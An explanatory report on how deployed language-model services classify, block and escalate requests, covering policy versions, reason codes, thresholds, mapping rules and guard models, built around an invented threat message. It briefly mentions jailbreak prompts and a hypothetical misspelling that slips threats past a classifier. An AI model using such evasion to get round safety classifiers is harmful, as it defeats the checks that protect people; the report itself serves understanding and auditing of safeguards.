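# Policy versions, reason codes and escalation to human review in deployed language model systems

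## How a request is checked, blocked or sent to a person

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft run these models as services, both in their own chat products and through APIs, which let other companies' software send requests. Each service normally has a safety policy, a written statement of what people may not use it for and what it may not produce. These policies typically prohibit threats of violence, instructions for making weapons and sexual material involving children. There is too much text for staff to read it all. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's checks must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Software therefore applies the policy first, and people mostly see the cases it passes on to them.

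Anyone who examines one of these decisions later depends on how the company recorded it. Companies rewrite their policies, so it matters which version applied. A policy version is one fixed state of the policy, with an identifier and the dates it was in force. A reason code is a value from a fixed list that gives the ground for the decision. Escalation means passing a case to a human reviewer, or from one reviewer to a more senior or specialised one.

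### The path of a request

The model receives the user's message together with the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the operator (the "system prompt"). In many services, a safety classifier also processes the message. This is a model, separate from the one that answers the user, that scores or labels text for possible policy violations. Anthropic builds its classifiers by prompting or further training its Claude language models to detect particular kinds of violation. Several classifiers can run at once during the conversation.

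An input check can block a request before the model produces any output. In OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 generator, a monitor checks all input text and images, and generation does not start if any of it violates policy.

If the message passes, the model writes its answer, and a second check covers the answer. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, by default applies the same filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm to both prompts and answers. Chat products commonly stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes, so a check that needs the whole answer comes too late for the pieces already on the screen. The moderation scores that OpenAI offers developers alongside a streamed answer have this limit because they arrive only once the answer is complete. Anthropic's streaming classifiers can cut an answer off in the middle. For its own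 enforcement, OpenAI can hold back the stream to a user who may be violating policy while it runs extra checks, according to its API guide to safety checks. If those checks fail, the user sees no tokens. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice that such a check is running is not a judgment about the user.

After the checks, a mapping rule applies a clause of the policy to the facts of the case to determine whether to allow, block or escalate. Blocking means deciding not to process a request or not to deliver an answer. Escalating means sending the case to a reviewer, a person who reads it in context and decides what the policy requires. Some services have further options. For example, *Refusals and fallback* explains that Anthropic lets developers pass a request that a classifier has declined to a different Claude model. The service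 can then store a decision record, which links the decision to its input, policy version, rule, reason code and action.

A request may be reviewed again later, when someone looks at the account as a whole. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to find conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Under OpenAI's API guide, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 receives an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user of a developer's app if the developer sends a stable identifier for each user, but it says it currently has no way to unblock an identifier. Trained staff at OpenAI assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, according to the company's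 *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Microsoft lets authorised employees confirm or correct its classifiers' decisions, except for customers it has approved for modified monitoring.

Not every service runs all of these steps. Google's *Safety settings* lists the adjustable filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the model's own behaviour sufficient for most uses. Protections against core harms, such as child endangerment, are always on. OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. So when a company builds a chat service on another company's model, two safety policies can apply to one message, and each company may hold part of the record.

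### A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier

A user who gets no help may have run into either of two mechanisms. The model that answers may have declined, or a separate classifier may have stopped the exchange. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes them by what the developer's software receives. When Claude itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, in the same form as a recipe or a poem. When a classifier intervenes, the response carries a machine-readable marker that generation stopped because of a refusal. (Anthropic uses the word "refusal" for both, which doesn't help.)

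Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and it need not look up a numbered rule or compare a score with a limit when it refuses. It may well give a reason, but that reason is also generated text, so an auditor can't treat it as a log entry showing which policy clause applied.

A classifier that blocks text operates outside the model. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers Gemini on the company's enterprise platform, describes the filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. When a filter blocks an answer, it empties the field that held the text, and the model gets no feedback. The system can record the category, the score and the setting that turned the score into a block.

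The model and the classifier can treat the same exchange differently. The classifier may block a question that the model would answer. OpenAI also warns developers that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. A flag on an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model did anything wrong.

The model and the safeguards around it also need separate tests. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its benchmark of difficult safety prompts without the system-level safeguards to see whether the model's underlying behaviour was good enough by itself. It did the same with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusal training, and noted that those results cover only one layer of protection. A refusal rate from such a test describes the model, not the share of harmful requests that the deployed service would let through, because in production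 classifiers also check the model's inputs and outputs.

When an Anthropic classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the reply. If Claude then declines, the user presumably sees ordinary text and can't tell the refusal from one Claude arrived at by itself. Only the service's own records could show whether a classifier was involved.

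### Scores and thresholds

Classifiers usually return more than a yes or no. OpenAI's moderation model returns an overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1. The score expresses the model's confidence that the text belongs in that category. One category is harassment that includes violence or serious harm towards a target. A score of 0.72 in that category would rate the text, not the likelihood that the writer will attack someone.

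A threshold is the score at which a mapping rule changes the action. Sample code in Google's documentation prompts a Gemini model to be as mean as possible and to list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter gives the answer a harassment probability of about 0.716, which Google rates "medium", and blocks it because the developer has chosen the strictest setting. The most lenient blocking setting, which stops only "high" ratings, would have let the same answer through.

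In the same documentation, a version of the sample for another programming language shows a harassment score of about 0.0003 for the same prompt and settings, and no block. Google doesn't explain the difference. The results probably differ because the filter scores the model's answer, and the model wrote two different answers. Even an identical request may therefore not lead to the same decision again.

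The probability that content is unsafe is also different from its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but a reader might find the second sentence more severe. Google's developer API blocks on probability alone, while its enterprise API considers both by default. Microsoft sets its thresholds by severity, and its default filters begin to block at "medium", the level it assigns to threats.

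Any threshold will catch some harmless text, and a company may want this. Anthropic builds a safety margin into its biology classifiers for Claude Fable 5, so they also catch content that is very likely benign.

Threats are hard to sort this way. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the moderation model's area under the precision-recall curve for each category. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really belong in the category, and recall is the share of texts belonging there that the classifier catches. Moving the threshold generally raises one and lowers the other. The area summarises both over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Sexual content scored 0.950, while threatening harassment scored 0.637, the lowest of the 13 categories. This ranking is only rough, because the tests date from September 2024 and true cases may have been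 more common in the test data for some categories than for others. Still, with a score of 0.637, a threshold low enough to catch most real threats will also catch a good deal of harmless angry text. This is the case for having a person decide on texts that score in a middle band.

### The message about Friday

In an invented example, a chat service has a safety policy, now in version 3, that forbids threats of violence. A user writes that he will make his former boss "pay on Friday". He may be planning to hurt the man, but he could equally be owed wages or have a date at an employment tribunal.

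The service's classifier scores the message 0.72 for threats. Under a mapping rule called V-2, the service sends scores from 0.6 to 0.9 to a reviewer and blocks anything above 0.9. So this message goes to a person, and the service stores the following record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Policy version | 3 |
| Rule | V-2 |
| Action | escalate |
| Reason code | THREAT_INTENT_UNCLEAR |

Now take an outsider who wants to check the decision. It could be the user himself, his former boss, a regulator, a court or a researcher. Such a person could reasonably ask:

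- Which policy applied when the message arrived, and in which version?
- Which rule fired?
- Why did the service treat this message as it did?
- Who looked at it, if anyone, and what could they see?
- Would the same message lead to the same decision today?

Some systems can return little more than the fact that a prompt was blocked. For example, Google's enterprise API has a value, BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED, for prompts that it rejects without giving a reason. In the sample response, the only other information is a token count.

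The word "blocked" alone doesn't show which policy version applied or why the request was stopped. It could mean that the classifier returned 0.91, that the message matched a list of banned phrases, or that a reviewer read the whole conversation and judged the threat to be real, under either version 2 or version 3 of the policy. The user couldn't tell which of these to dispute, and an auditor couldn't rerun the case without knowing which policy and rule to apply.

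When OpenAI repeatedly blocks a person's legitimate requests, it asks them to send support the exact safety message, the model, the date and time with the time zone, and the request ID if they have one. These details help staff find the log entry, but if it contains only "blocked", staff cannot learn from it why the request was blocked.

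## What a policy version is and what has to be versioned

The record of the message about Friday gives the policy version as 3. That number helps an outsider only if it leads to one particular text that nobody has edited since. A complete policy version has five parts:

- a fixed text, so that even a small correction produces a new version
- an identifier that no other text shares
- the dates between which it applied
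- the person or body that wrote or approved it
- the stated reason for changing the previous version

With the first three, an auditor can work out which rules covered a message. The other two matter when somebody asks whether the change was proper. If the invented service had adopted version 3 two days after a newspaper story about a threat the service had missed, the auditor would want to know who approved the change and what problem they meant it to fix.

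A policy can be published weeks before it takes effect, so a version record needs the effective date. Anthropic published a new usage policy on 8 October 2026, but it took effect on 12 November (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). A request sent on 20 October therefore fell under the old text, although the new one was already online. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, captured the new text on 21 October and lists the effective date separately. An archive that kept only the capture date would date the new rules about three weeks too early. ConductAtlas also stores a hash, a short string computed from the text. Changing a single character changes the hash, so a reader can use it to check whether two copies match.

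Anthropic gives a day but no hour or time zone. When it is late evening on 11 November in Los Angeles, it is already 12 November in Berlin. This will rarely matter, but it is a reason to store the version itself in the decision record, so that an auditor doesn't have to infer it from the date.

### Five layers that change separately

A label like "Version 3" stands for at least five things that shape the decision on a message, and a company can change any of them separately.

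The public usage policy lists what customers may not do. Anthropic revises its policy about once a year. The public text is not always the one that applied, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to agree different use restrictions with certain government customers.

A second document may describe how the model should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which covers, for example, whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec sets out the behaviour OpenAI wants and leaves training methods and the enforcement of product rules to other documents. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, and training can lag behind the text. The Spec that was current on a given day therefore doesn't show how the deployed model behaved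 that day, so the record needs to include the model's name as well.

A mismatch between model and policy versions can also distort measurements. OpenAI found broad improvement in how well its successive models complied with the Spec and considered most of it genuine, but attributed a small part to having measured older models against newer policies.

Internal enforcement guidance tells reviewers how to apply the policy to actual cases. OpenAI trains its reviewers on its policies and protocols, and it keeps changing its review processes and escalation criteria in response to new risks and expert advice. Its description of this work gives no dates or version numbers for those changes. The Model Spec may not record them either, since OpenAI doesn't intend it to contain every internal policy distinction. Some guidance is public, such as a help article Anthropic published in 2025 with examples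 of prohibited uses of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Anthropic stressed that the article did not replace the policy, but an auditor would still want the article's date, because an example can settle a borderline case.

The fourth layer is the classifier. A company can change its weights (the numbers learned in training) or its prompt (the written instructions that tell a general-purpose model what to look for). Anthropic formally separates this layer from the usage policy and warns users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy.

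Finally, thresholds have to be versioned. A threshold may be just a number in a settings file, which staff can change in minutes without retraining a model.

A lot can change in the invented service while its public text stays the same. Each row of this table shows a change to one layer below that text, with everything else left as it was.

| Layer | Change | What happens to the message about Friday |
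|---|---|---|
| Document on model behaviour | The model should ask what an angry user means before it answers | The reply may change, but the message still goes to a reviewer |
| Internal guidance | Reviewers should treat a named day as a sign of planning | The reviewer is more likely to find a violation |
| Classifier | The company retrains it, and the score falls from 0.72 to 0.55 | The service allows the message, and nobody reviews it |
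| Threshold | The lower limit of rule V-2 rises from 0.6 to 0.75 | The service allows the message, and nobody reviews it |

The last two changes have the same effect on this message but need different fixes. If the classifier has become worse at recognising veiled threats, lowering the threshold would send this message to a reviewer again, along with a lot of harmless text. If someone set the threshold too high, moving it back solves the problem. An auditor can't tell which of these happened from a record that contains only "policy version 3".

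Public policy texts can stay unchanged for long periods. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June of that year, forbids people to use the company's products to help with or encourage violence or intimidation against people, animals or property. The November 2026 policy has the same clause, word for word. Anthropic replaced its models several times between those dates.

The sentence about enforcement did change. In 2024 Anthropic could restrict an account if it learned that the user had violated the policy. Now it can do so if it suspects that the user may have, and it has added warnings and limits to the list of possible measures. On paper, Anthropic now needs less certainty before it acts, and a reader who compared only the clause on violence would miss this.

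### How Anthropic and OpenAI keep their histories

The current policy page, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), shows an effective date at the top and links to the previous version and a PDF copy. The archived text of June 2024 has a notice that a newer version has replaced it and a link to the version before it. The archive goes back at least to Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect on 15 September that year. Anthropic doesn't number these texts, so in practice the effective date identifies each version. The policy pages don't name an approver, and the reasons for changes appear in separate announcements.

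Whether a request is allowed can depend on which version of a policy is in effect. Anthropic's June 2024 usage policy prohibited political lobbying, including direct communication with officials to influence their decisions. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) reports that users complained this also hindered policy research and civic education. From 15 September 2025, the company limited the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and to the targeting of voters and campaigns. A request to draft an honest letter urging a legislator to support a bill therefore broke the rules before that date but was apparently allowed afterwards.

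Other revisions may change only the wording. In the same 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it had rewritten its section on law enforcement because the old exceptions made the section hard to understand, but that what it allowed and prohibited stayed the same. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) records a smaller change. On 6 March, the site detected that Anthropic had shortened the heading "Anthropic Usage Policy" to "Usage Policy". It found no other change and rated the severity as low.

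Under the definition above, a new heading should count as a new version, because the text and its hash have changed. This is little burden if the edit is labeled "heading only" in the change log. If the company could instead decide which edits were too small to record, outsiders would have to trust its judgment every time.

The 2026 revision is harder to classify. Anthropic described most of it as clarification. It moved its rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites from four sections into a new section on deceptive campaigns, and added a ban on sustained and needless abuse of its models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, reports Anthropic's position that most of the new wording reflects what it already enforced, but argues that once a rule is explicit in the text, a customer or a company's own lawyers can hold a product team to it.

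If the new text mostly describes earlier enforcement, then for a while Anthropic enforced distinctions that users could not find spelled out in its public text.

 

Summaries of changes need checking against the texts. The June 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already prohibited producing, modifying or designing weapons, but ConductAtlas reported that the updated policy "now explicitly prohibits weapons development". Anthropic has since written a much longer section on weapons, which covers targeting software and armed drones, for example.

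OpenAI's Model Spec has a tidier history. Each release can have its own dated web address, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* links to one ending in 2026-10-29. OpenAI also keeps the source text on GitHub, with release notes and an archive of released versions. The archive starts with the second release, of 12 February 2025, so it omits the first version from 2024. OpenAI no longer promises a blog post for each update, so anyone following the changes has to watch the Spec's own site. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments, whose members OpenAI doesn't name, approves the final text.

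The updates vary a lot in size. The 18 August 2026 update, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), included clearer principles on relationships with teenage users, a new section on capabilities and limits, and "a few other small changes and copy edits". Ten weeks later, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values.

A change log saves time, but it is the company's own description of what it changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, instead worked from a comparison of the old and new texts. According to one log entry, the section on controlling side effects became a "user-level principle". It was previously at the root level, which users and developers can't override, and now a user's explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change but cited an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it made no practical difference. The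 new Spec also dropped sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described this as deleting style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style, an argument readers can have only because both texts are available.

### The European Commission's archive

A company controls its own archive, so an independent copy is useful. The European Commission runs one for digital services, the Digital Services Terms and Conditions Database. The database uses software from Open Terms Archive, a French initiative, and the Commission has operated its own installation since December 2023, according to the initiative's *Platform-to-Business Compliance (P2B)*.

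According to the European Commission's *Digital Services Terms and Conditions Database User Guide*, staff or contractors enter the web address of each document by hand. A program then visits these addresses every six hours and stores a new version if the text has changed. The database keeps the plain text and the original web page separately. A reader can open a document's history, pick a date and see the old paragraph in red and the new one in green. At its launch, the database covered 790 documents from more than 400 services. Regulators can use it, for example, to check whether a platform gave its business users advance notice of a change.

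The program records a moved comma in the same way as a new paragraph, so the number of versions is a poor measure of how often the rules changed. It also records only what is on the page, so the database has no approver, reason or effective date unless the page gives one. The database doesn't cover internal guidance, classifiers or thresholds.

Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) used the database to study the rules of 31 very large platforms and search engines in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*. In July 2026 they retrieved 480 documents, including 47 for TikTok Shop and only one for Meta AI. For a service like TikTok Shop, "the policy version" on a given day is a combination of dozens of texts, each with its own history. A decision record would have to name the document as well as the version.

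### Pinning a version or following the latest

Companies that build on someone else's model or filter can either pin a version, which means their software keeps using it until they decide to switch, or always use the latest.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a service that puts configurable filters around language models, supports pinning directly. *Deploy your guardrail*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that the customer edits a working draft, creates a version (a snapshot of the guardrail) when the draft is ready, and has the live application call that version. Later edits to the draft don't change the snapshot. *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail Version*, from Turbot, which sells tools for managing cloud accounts, describes these versions as numbered and immutable. Customers can also create versions to compare two configurations, according to AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion*.

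This covers the fixed text and the identifier quite well, but it covers the reason for a change less well, because AWS makes the description of a new version optional. A customer could have 14 versions and no note on why any of them was created. A snapshot of the customer's settings also does not by itself capture the model that does the scoring.

An alias, at the other extreme, is a fixed name that points to whatever is newest. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 November the company moved the alias "chat-latest" to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI will keep moving the alias regularly and recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production use instead. It also tells developers to expect behaviour to change between snapshots, even when they send identical messages.

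Following the latest version brings improvements without any work, but decisions then change on a day the developer didn't choose. Suppose the invented service set its limit of 0.6 after careful tests with one classifier, and the supplier then moves the alias to a new one that gives lower scores to the same threats. The limit in the settings file is still 0.6, but more threats now get through. Anyone who investigates later also has to find out which classifier the alias pointed to that day. The service can avoid this last problem by storing the exact snapshot name with every decision.

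Pinning a model version prevents unexpected changes but also delays fixes. If users discover that a deliberate misspelling gets threats past the classifier, and the supplier fixes this in the next version, the pinned service stays exposed until its staff have tested the new version and switched. Suppliers also retire old models, so pinning usually only postpones the change. For a service that has to explain its decisions, pinning still seems the better default, provided someone is responsible for testing new versions promptly and can switch quickly in an emergency.

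A developer can't pin everything, though. Anthropic's November 2026 policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including developers who would have preferred the 2025 text.

### Legal duties to publish changes

Lawmakers have started to require version histories, but mostly for frontier safety frameworks rather than the kind of policy discussed here. A frontier safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's plan for assessing and limiting the most severe risks from its strongest models.

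The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for a changelog with every update of a signatory's framework. The changelog has to describe how and why the framework changed and give a version number and a date, which covers every part of the five-part definition except the approver. It is mainly for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, which gets access to the updated framework within five business days. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

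California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, applies its framework duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their framework and review it at least once a year. If they materially modify it, they have 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. A changed framework could therefore apply for up to a month before outsiders see it, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material.

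Neither text is much help to the user who wrote about Friday. SB 53 frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A threat against one former boss falls far below that threshold. Frameworks can still affect individual messages indirectly. If a framework requires stronger protection against biological weapons once a model reaches a certain capability, the company may add a biology classifier that blocks messages. The changelog would record the new requirement, but the company could later change the classifier's threshold without changing the framework.

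### The same text with a retrained classifier

Suppose the invented service retrains its threat classifier without changing the policy, the guidance or the thresholds. Before the switch, staff run 10,000 stored messages through both classifiers and find that the action changes for 300 of them. The new classifier passes 240 messages that the old one sent to a reviewer, including the message about Friday, and sends a reviewer 60 that the old one passed. If the service switches to the new classifier, is it still applying version 3?

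One can argue that the policy has changed. A version number is meant to identify the rules behind a decision, but "version 3" now covers two different decisions on the same message. Whether a person looks at the message has changed, and that is what matters to the user and his former boss. If only edits to the text count as policy changes, a company that wants to be more lenient without announcing it can also retrain the classifier and keep an empty change log.

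The objection is that every model update would then be a policy change. A company with several classifiers might issue new versions every week, and the few changes that alter what people may do would be hard to find in a log with hundreds of entries. Treating a model update as a policy change also seems to confuse a rule with its application. When a new judge takes over a court, the statute stays the same, even if some cases come out differently. A retrained classifier may well apply version 3 more faithfully than the old one did. Perhaps the 240 messages were mostly from people with wage claims and should never have gone to a reviewer.

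The comparison with judges is limited, because a judge normally gives reasons that others can check against the statute, while a classifier returns only a score. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.55 whether the classifier now applies the policy more accurately or no longer detects a certain kind of threat.

Still, the objection is right about the name. "Policy version" is more useful if it refers only to the text, and the classifier, the guidance and the thresholds have separate identifiers. The record for the Friday message would then show policy version 3 with, say, classifier 12 and threshold set 5. A record made after the retraining would show classifier 13 and the same policy version, so an auditor could see at once which part had changed.

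This leaves open which classifier changes a company should announce to the public. It could announce those that alter more than a certain share of decisions, but a small overall share can include a large change for one type of case. In the example, only 3% of the actions changed. If most of the 240 messages were threats against former employers, the service has nearly stopped reviewing that kind of threat, yet the company would not have to announce the change under a 5% limit. Breaking the results down by type of case would help, although someone would have to choose the types.

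The distinction between text and classifier is weakest when the classifier is a language model working from a prompt. Someone at the service might add "Treat a named day as a sign of planning" to that prompt, the same sentence that was guidance for reviewers in the table above. It is a written rule about what counts as a threat, so it needs a date, an approver and a reason, even if the company classifies it as software.

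## Mapping rules: from policy text to a decision

"Treat a named day as a sign of planning" is a usable instruction, but it leaves a lot open. A user with a tribunal hearing on Friday also names a day. And if the day does count as a sign of planning, a reviewer or a model still has to know whether to block the message or pass it on. A complete mapping rule settles such points in advance. It has six parts:

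- an identifier that a decision record can cite
- the section of the policy that the rule applies
- a trigger, the condition that makes the rule relevant
- an exclusion, a condition that switches the rule off even though the trigger holds
- a precedence, which fixes whether the service checks this rule before or after the others
- an action, such as allow, block or escalate

The rule fires when a message meets the trigger condition but not the exclusion. Policy writers can widen the trigger to catch more violations or widen the exclusion to let more harmless messages through.

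So far, this report has given only the identifier, trigger and actions of the invented service's rule V-2. Here is the full rule, next to a new rule, V-1, which the service adds for people who report threats.

| Part | V-1 | V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy section | Threats of violence | Threats of violence |
| Trigger | The user reports a threat that someone else made | The threat score is 0.6 or higher |
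| Exclusion | The user supports the threat or offers to help | The user is plainly writing fiction |
| Precedence | First | Second |
| Action | Allow | Escalate up to 0.9, block above that |

V-2 has two actions, so it is strictly two rules under one identifier. Splitting it would be cleaner, because "V-2" in a record doesn't by itself show whether the service blocked the message or sent it to a person.

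To apply V-1, a person or a model has to understand who is threatening whom, while the other trigger only requires comparing a score with 0.6, which any program can do.

### When two rules match one message

Suppose a woman writes, "My ex texted that he'll make me pay on Friday. Should I go to the police?" Her message contains the wording of a real threat, and the classifier scores it 0.93. Both rules match. Under V-1 the service answers her, but under V-2 it blocks her request for help, even though she may be in danger.

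Software will resolve this conflict even if nobody at the company has thought about it, perhaps by applying whichever rule comes first in a settings file. An engineer tidying the file could then change what happens to the woman without editing any rule. The company therefore has to specify the order and version it, as it does the rules.

An exception that permits something has to come before the prohibition it limits. If the most severe action always took precedence, exceptions like V-1 would be useless. "Allow" is the mildest action, so V-2 would override V-1 whenever the two conflicted.

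Checking exceptions first is risky too, because an exception that is too broad lets real threats through before the service ever reaches the prohibition. Take the message "My mate says he'll make our boss pay on Friday, and I'm driving him there." The user is reporting someone else's threat, so V-1's trigger holds. Only the exclusion stops V-1 from allowing the message and sends the service on to V-2. (The original message about Friday reports nobody else's threat, so it still goes to a reviewer under V-2.)

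In computer science, a decision list is an ordered set of rules in which the first matching rule determines the decision. It needs a default for messages that match no rule. The invented service allows these messages by default.

### Three ways to carry out the mapping

A company can write its rules into a table, train a classifier on examples of the policy, or give the policy text to a model each time it needs a decision. Most large services probably combine these methods.

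A table can be a settings file or part of a policy engine, a program that evaluates rules stored separately from the rest of the software. The company can change a threshold by editing a row. An auditor can see which row applied, and the same facts always lead to the same action. However, another component has to supply those facts. The table can compare a score of 0.72 with a threshold of 0.6, but it doesn't show how that component turned an angry message into 0.72.

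That component is often a classifier trained on a fixed list of categories. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers build such a classifier by collecting thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content and labelling them under the policy. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the company changes the policy, it has to retrain the classifier, usually with new labels. After a decision, an auditor can inspect the score, the category and any training examples the company kept, but none of these shows which clause of the policy led to the decision.

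OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works the third way. It is a pair of models, released in October 2025, that anyone can download and modify. The developer supplies a written policy and the content to check, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer can change the policy by editing the text. The models were developed from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power.

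Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a set-up in which the written policy is the system message and the model's reply ends in VIOLATION or SAFE. The service still needs a small table of rules to turn VIOLATION into a block or an escalation.

| Implementation | What a policy change requires | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Table or policy engine | Editing and testing a row | The rule that fired and the facts it used |
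| Trained classifier | New labels and retraining | Score, category, training data |
| Model that reads the policy | Editing and testing the text | Policy text, verdict, written reasoning |

Having a model read the policy for every decision is slow and expensive, and it isn't always more accurate. OpenAI has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. For subjects like biology and self-harm, it therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and has Safety Reasoner review only that. A message the fast classifiers miss never reaches Safety Reasoner, so OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible.

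OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models had to apply several policies at once and got credit only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got every label right in 46.3% of cases, and Safety Reasoner did so in 52.2%. The models' written reasoning can also contain invented content that doesn't reflect the developer's policy.

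### Whether a new text changes the verdicts

A policy-reading model is attractive because changing the policy requires only new text, but the model's verdicts may not change to match. Li and colleagues tested directly whether they do.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took cases that violated a supplied policy and deleted only the rules each case broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply user-written policies, switched in only 36%. If a company drops a rule from its policy, its model could therefore keep flagging the same messages, apparently because they resemble what the model learned to flag in training.

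The order of the rules also affected accuracy. It shouldn't have, because the rules did not depend on one another and so meant the same in any order. When the researchers shuffled the list, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about three points with reasoning off and did not fall with reasoning on.

Li and colleagues then trained their own model, also called LPG, on policy lists that varied from example to example, so that it couldn't rely on memorising rules or their positions. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 76.7% for DynaGuard-8B. Most of that lead came from one benchmark, whose training portion was part of LPG's training data. On the other, which included shuffled lists and deleted rules, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%.

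LPG is about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with reasoning because it carries out its intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of words. It outputs a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 4". An auditor gets the policy number but no written explanation of how the model chose it.

A service that relies on a policy-reading model should test an edited policy as it would test new software. If a rule has been deleted, staff can run cases that only that rule covered and check that the verdicts change.

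### Learning rules from labelled cases

Policy texts are usually too general to settle difficult cases, whichever of these methods a company uses. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) proposes a method called LEDGER to fill the gaps. LEDGER leaves the official text unchanged and adds a separate "decision playbook" of about ten rules, learned from 240 to 480 labelled examples.

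A strong model writes the rules in advance, and a cheaper one applies them together with the policy. Neither the cheaper model nor the policy changes during training. Each rule has the six parts described above, with the label it assigns in place of an action. For example, rule S2.B1 in one playbook treats swearing for emphasis, self-mockery or affection as normal speech, unless it is aimed at a particular person as an insult.

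Under the playbook, the model should check the exceptions in each section of the policy, then the violation rules, before moving on to the next section. If nothing applies, it uses the policy text. It names the rules it used in every answer.

These citations make it possible to score each rule separately. A fix is a case that the policy alone got wrong and the model now gets right. A regression is the reverse. The net gain is the number of fixes minus the number of regressions, and for a whole playbook, dividing it by the number of cases gives the change in accuracy:

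change in accuracy = (fixes − regressions) / cases

On one dataset of 500 posts, the playbook fixed 79 errors and caused 37 new ones, raising accuracy from 60.2% to 68.6%.

LEDGER locks a rule, so that later rounds can't alter it, if it passes four tests. At least 80% of the answers that cite the rule must be right, and at least 80% of the changes it makes must be fixes. It must also produce a net gain and not add false positives for protected groups overall. LEDGER deletes rules that the model never cites, along with most of those that do more harm than good. The strong model rewrites the rest, typically by tightening their exclusions.

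Badhe and Tiwari tested the method on three public datasets. HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. SBIC.v2 contains social media posts where prejudice is more often implied, such as jokes that depend on a stereotype. Unfair-ToS contains clauses from terms of service, which the model checks against EU consumer law. The main measure is macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

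| Dataset | Macro-F1, policy alone | Macro-F1 with playbook | Fixes and regressions | Subgroup false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 58.9 | 68.4 | 79 and 37 | 40.9% → 16.8% |
| SBIC.v2 | 69.5 | 73.7 | 49 and 25 | 7.4% → 18.5% |
| Unfair-ToS | 74.9 | 86.0 | 46 and 9 | 19.2% → 9.8% |

The gains range from 4.2 to 11.1 points. For the two sets of posts, the last column shows the share of non-hateful posts mentioning a protected group that the model called hateful. On HateXplain, this share fell by 24.1 percentage points, from 56 of 137 posts to 23. For contracts, the "subgroups" are topics such as liability or termination. The model condemned 17.6% of lawful termination clauses with the policy alone and none with the playbook.

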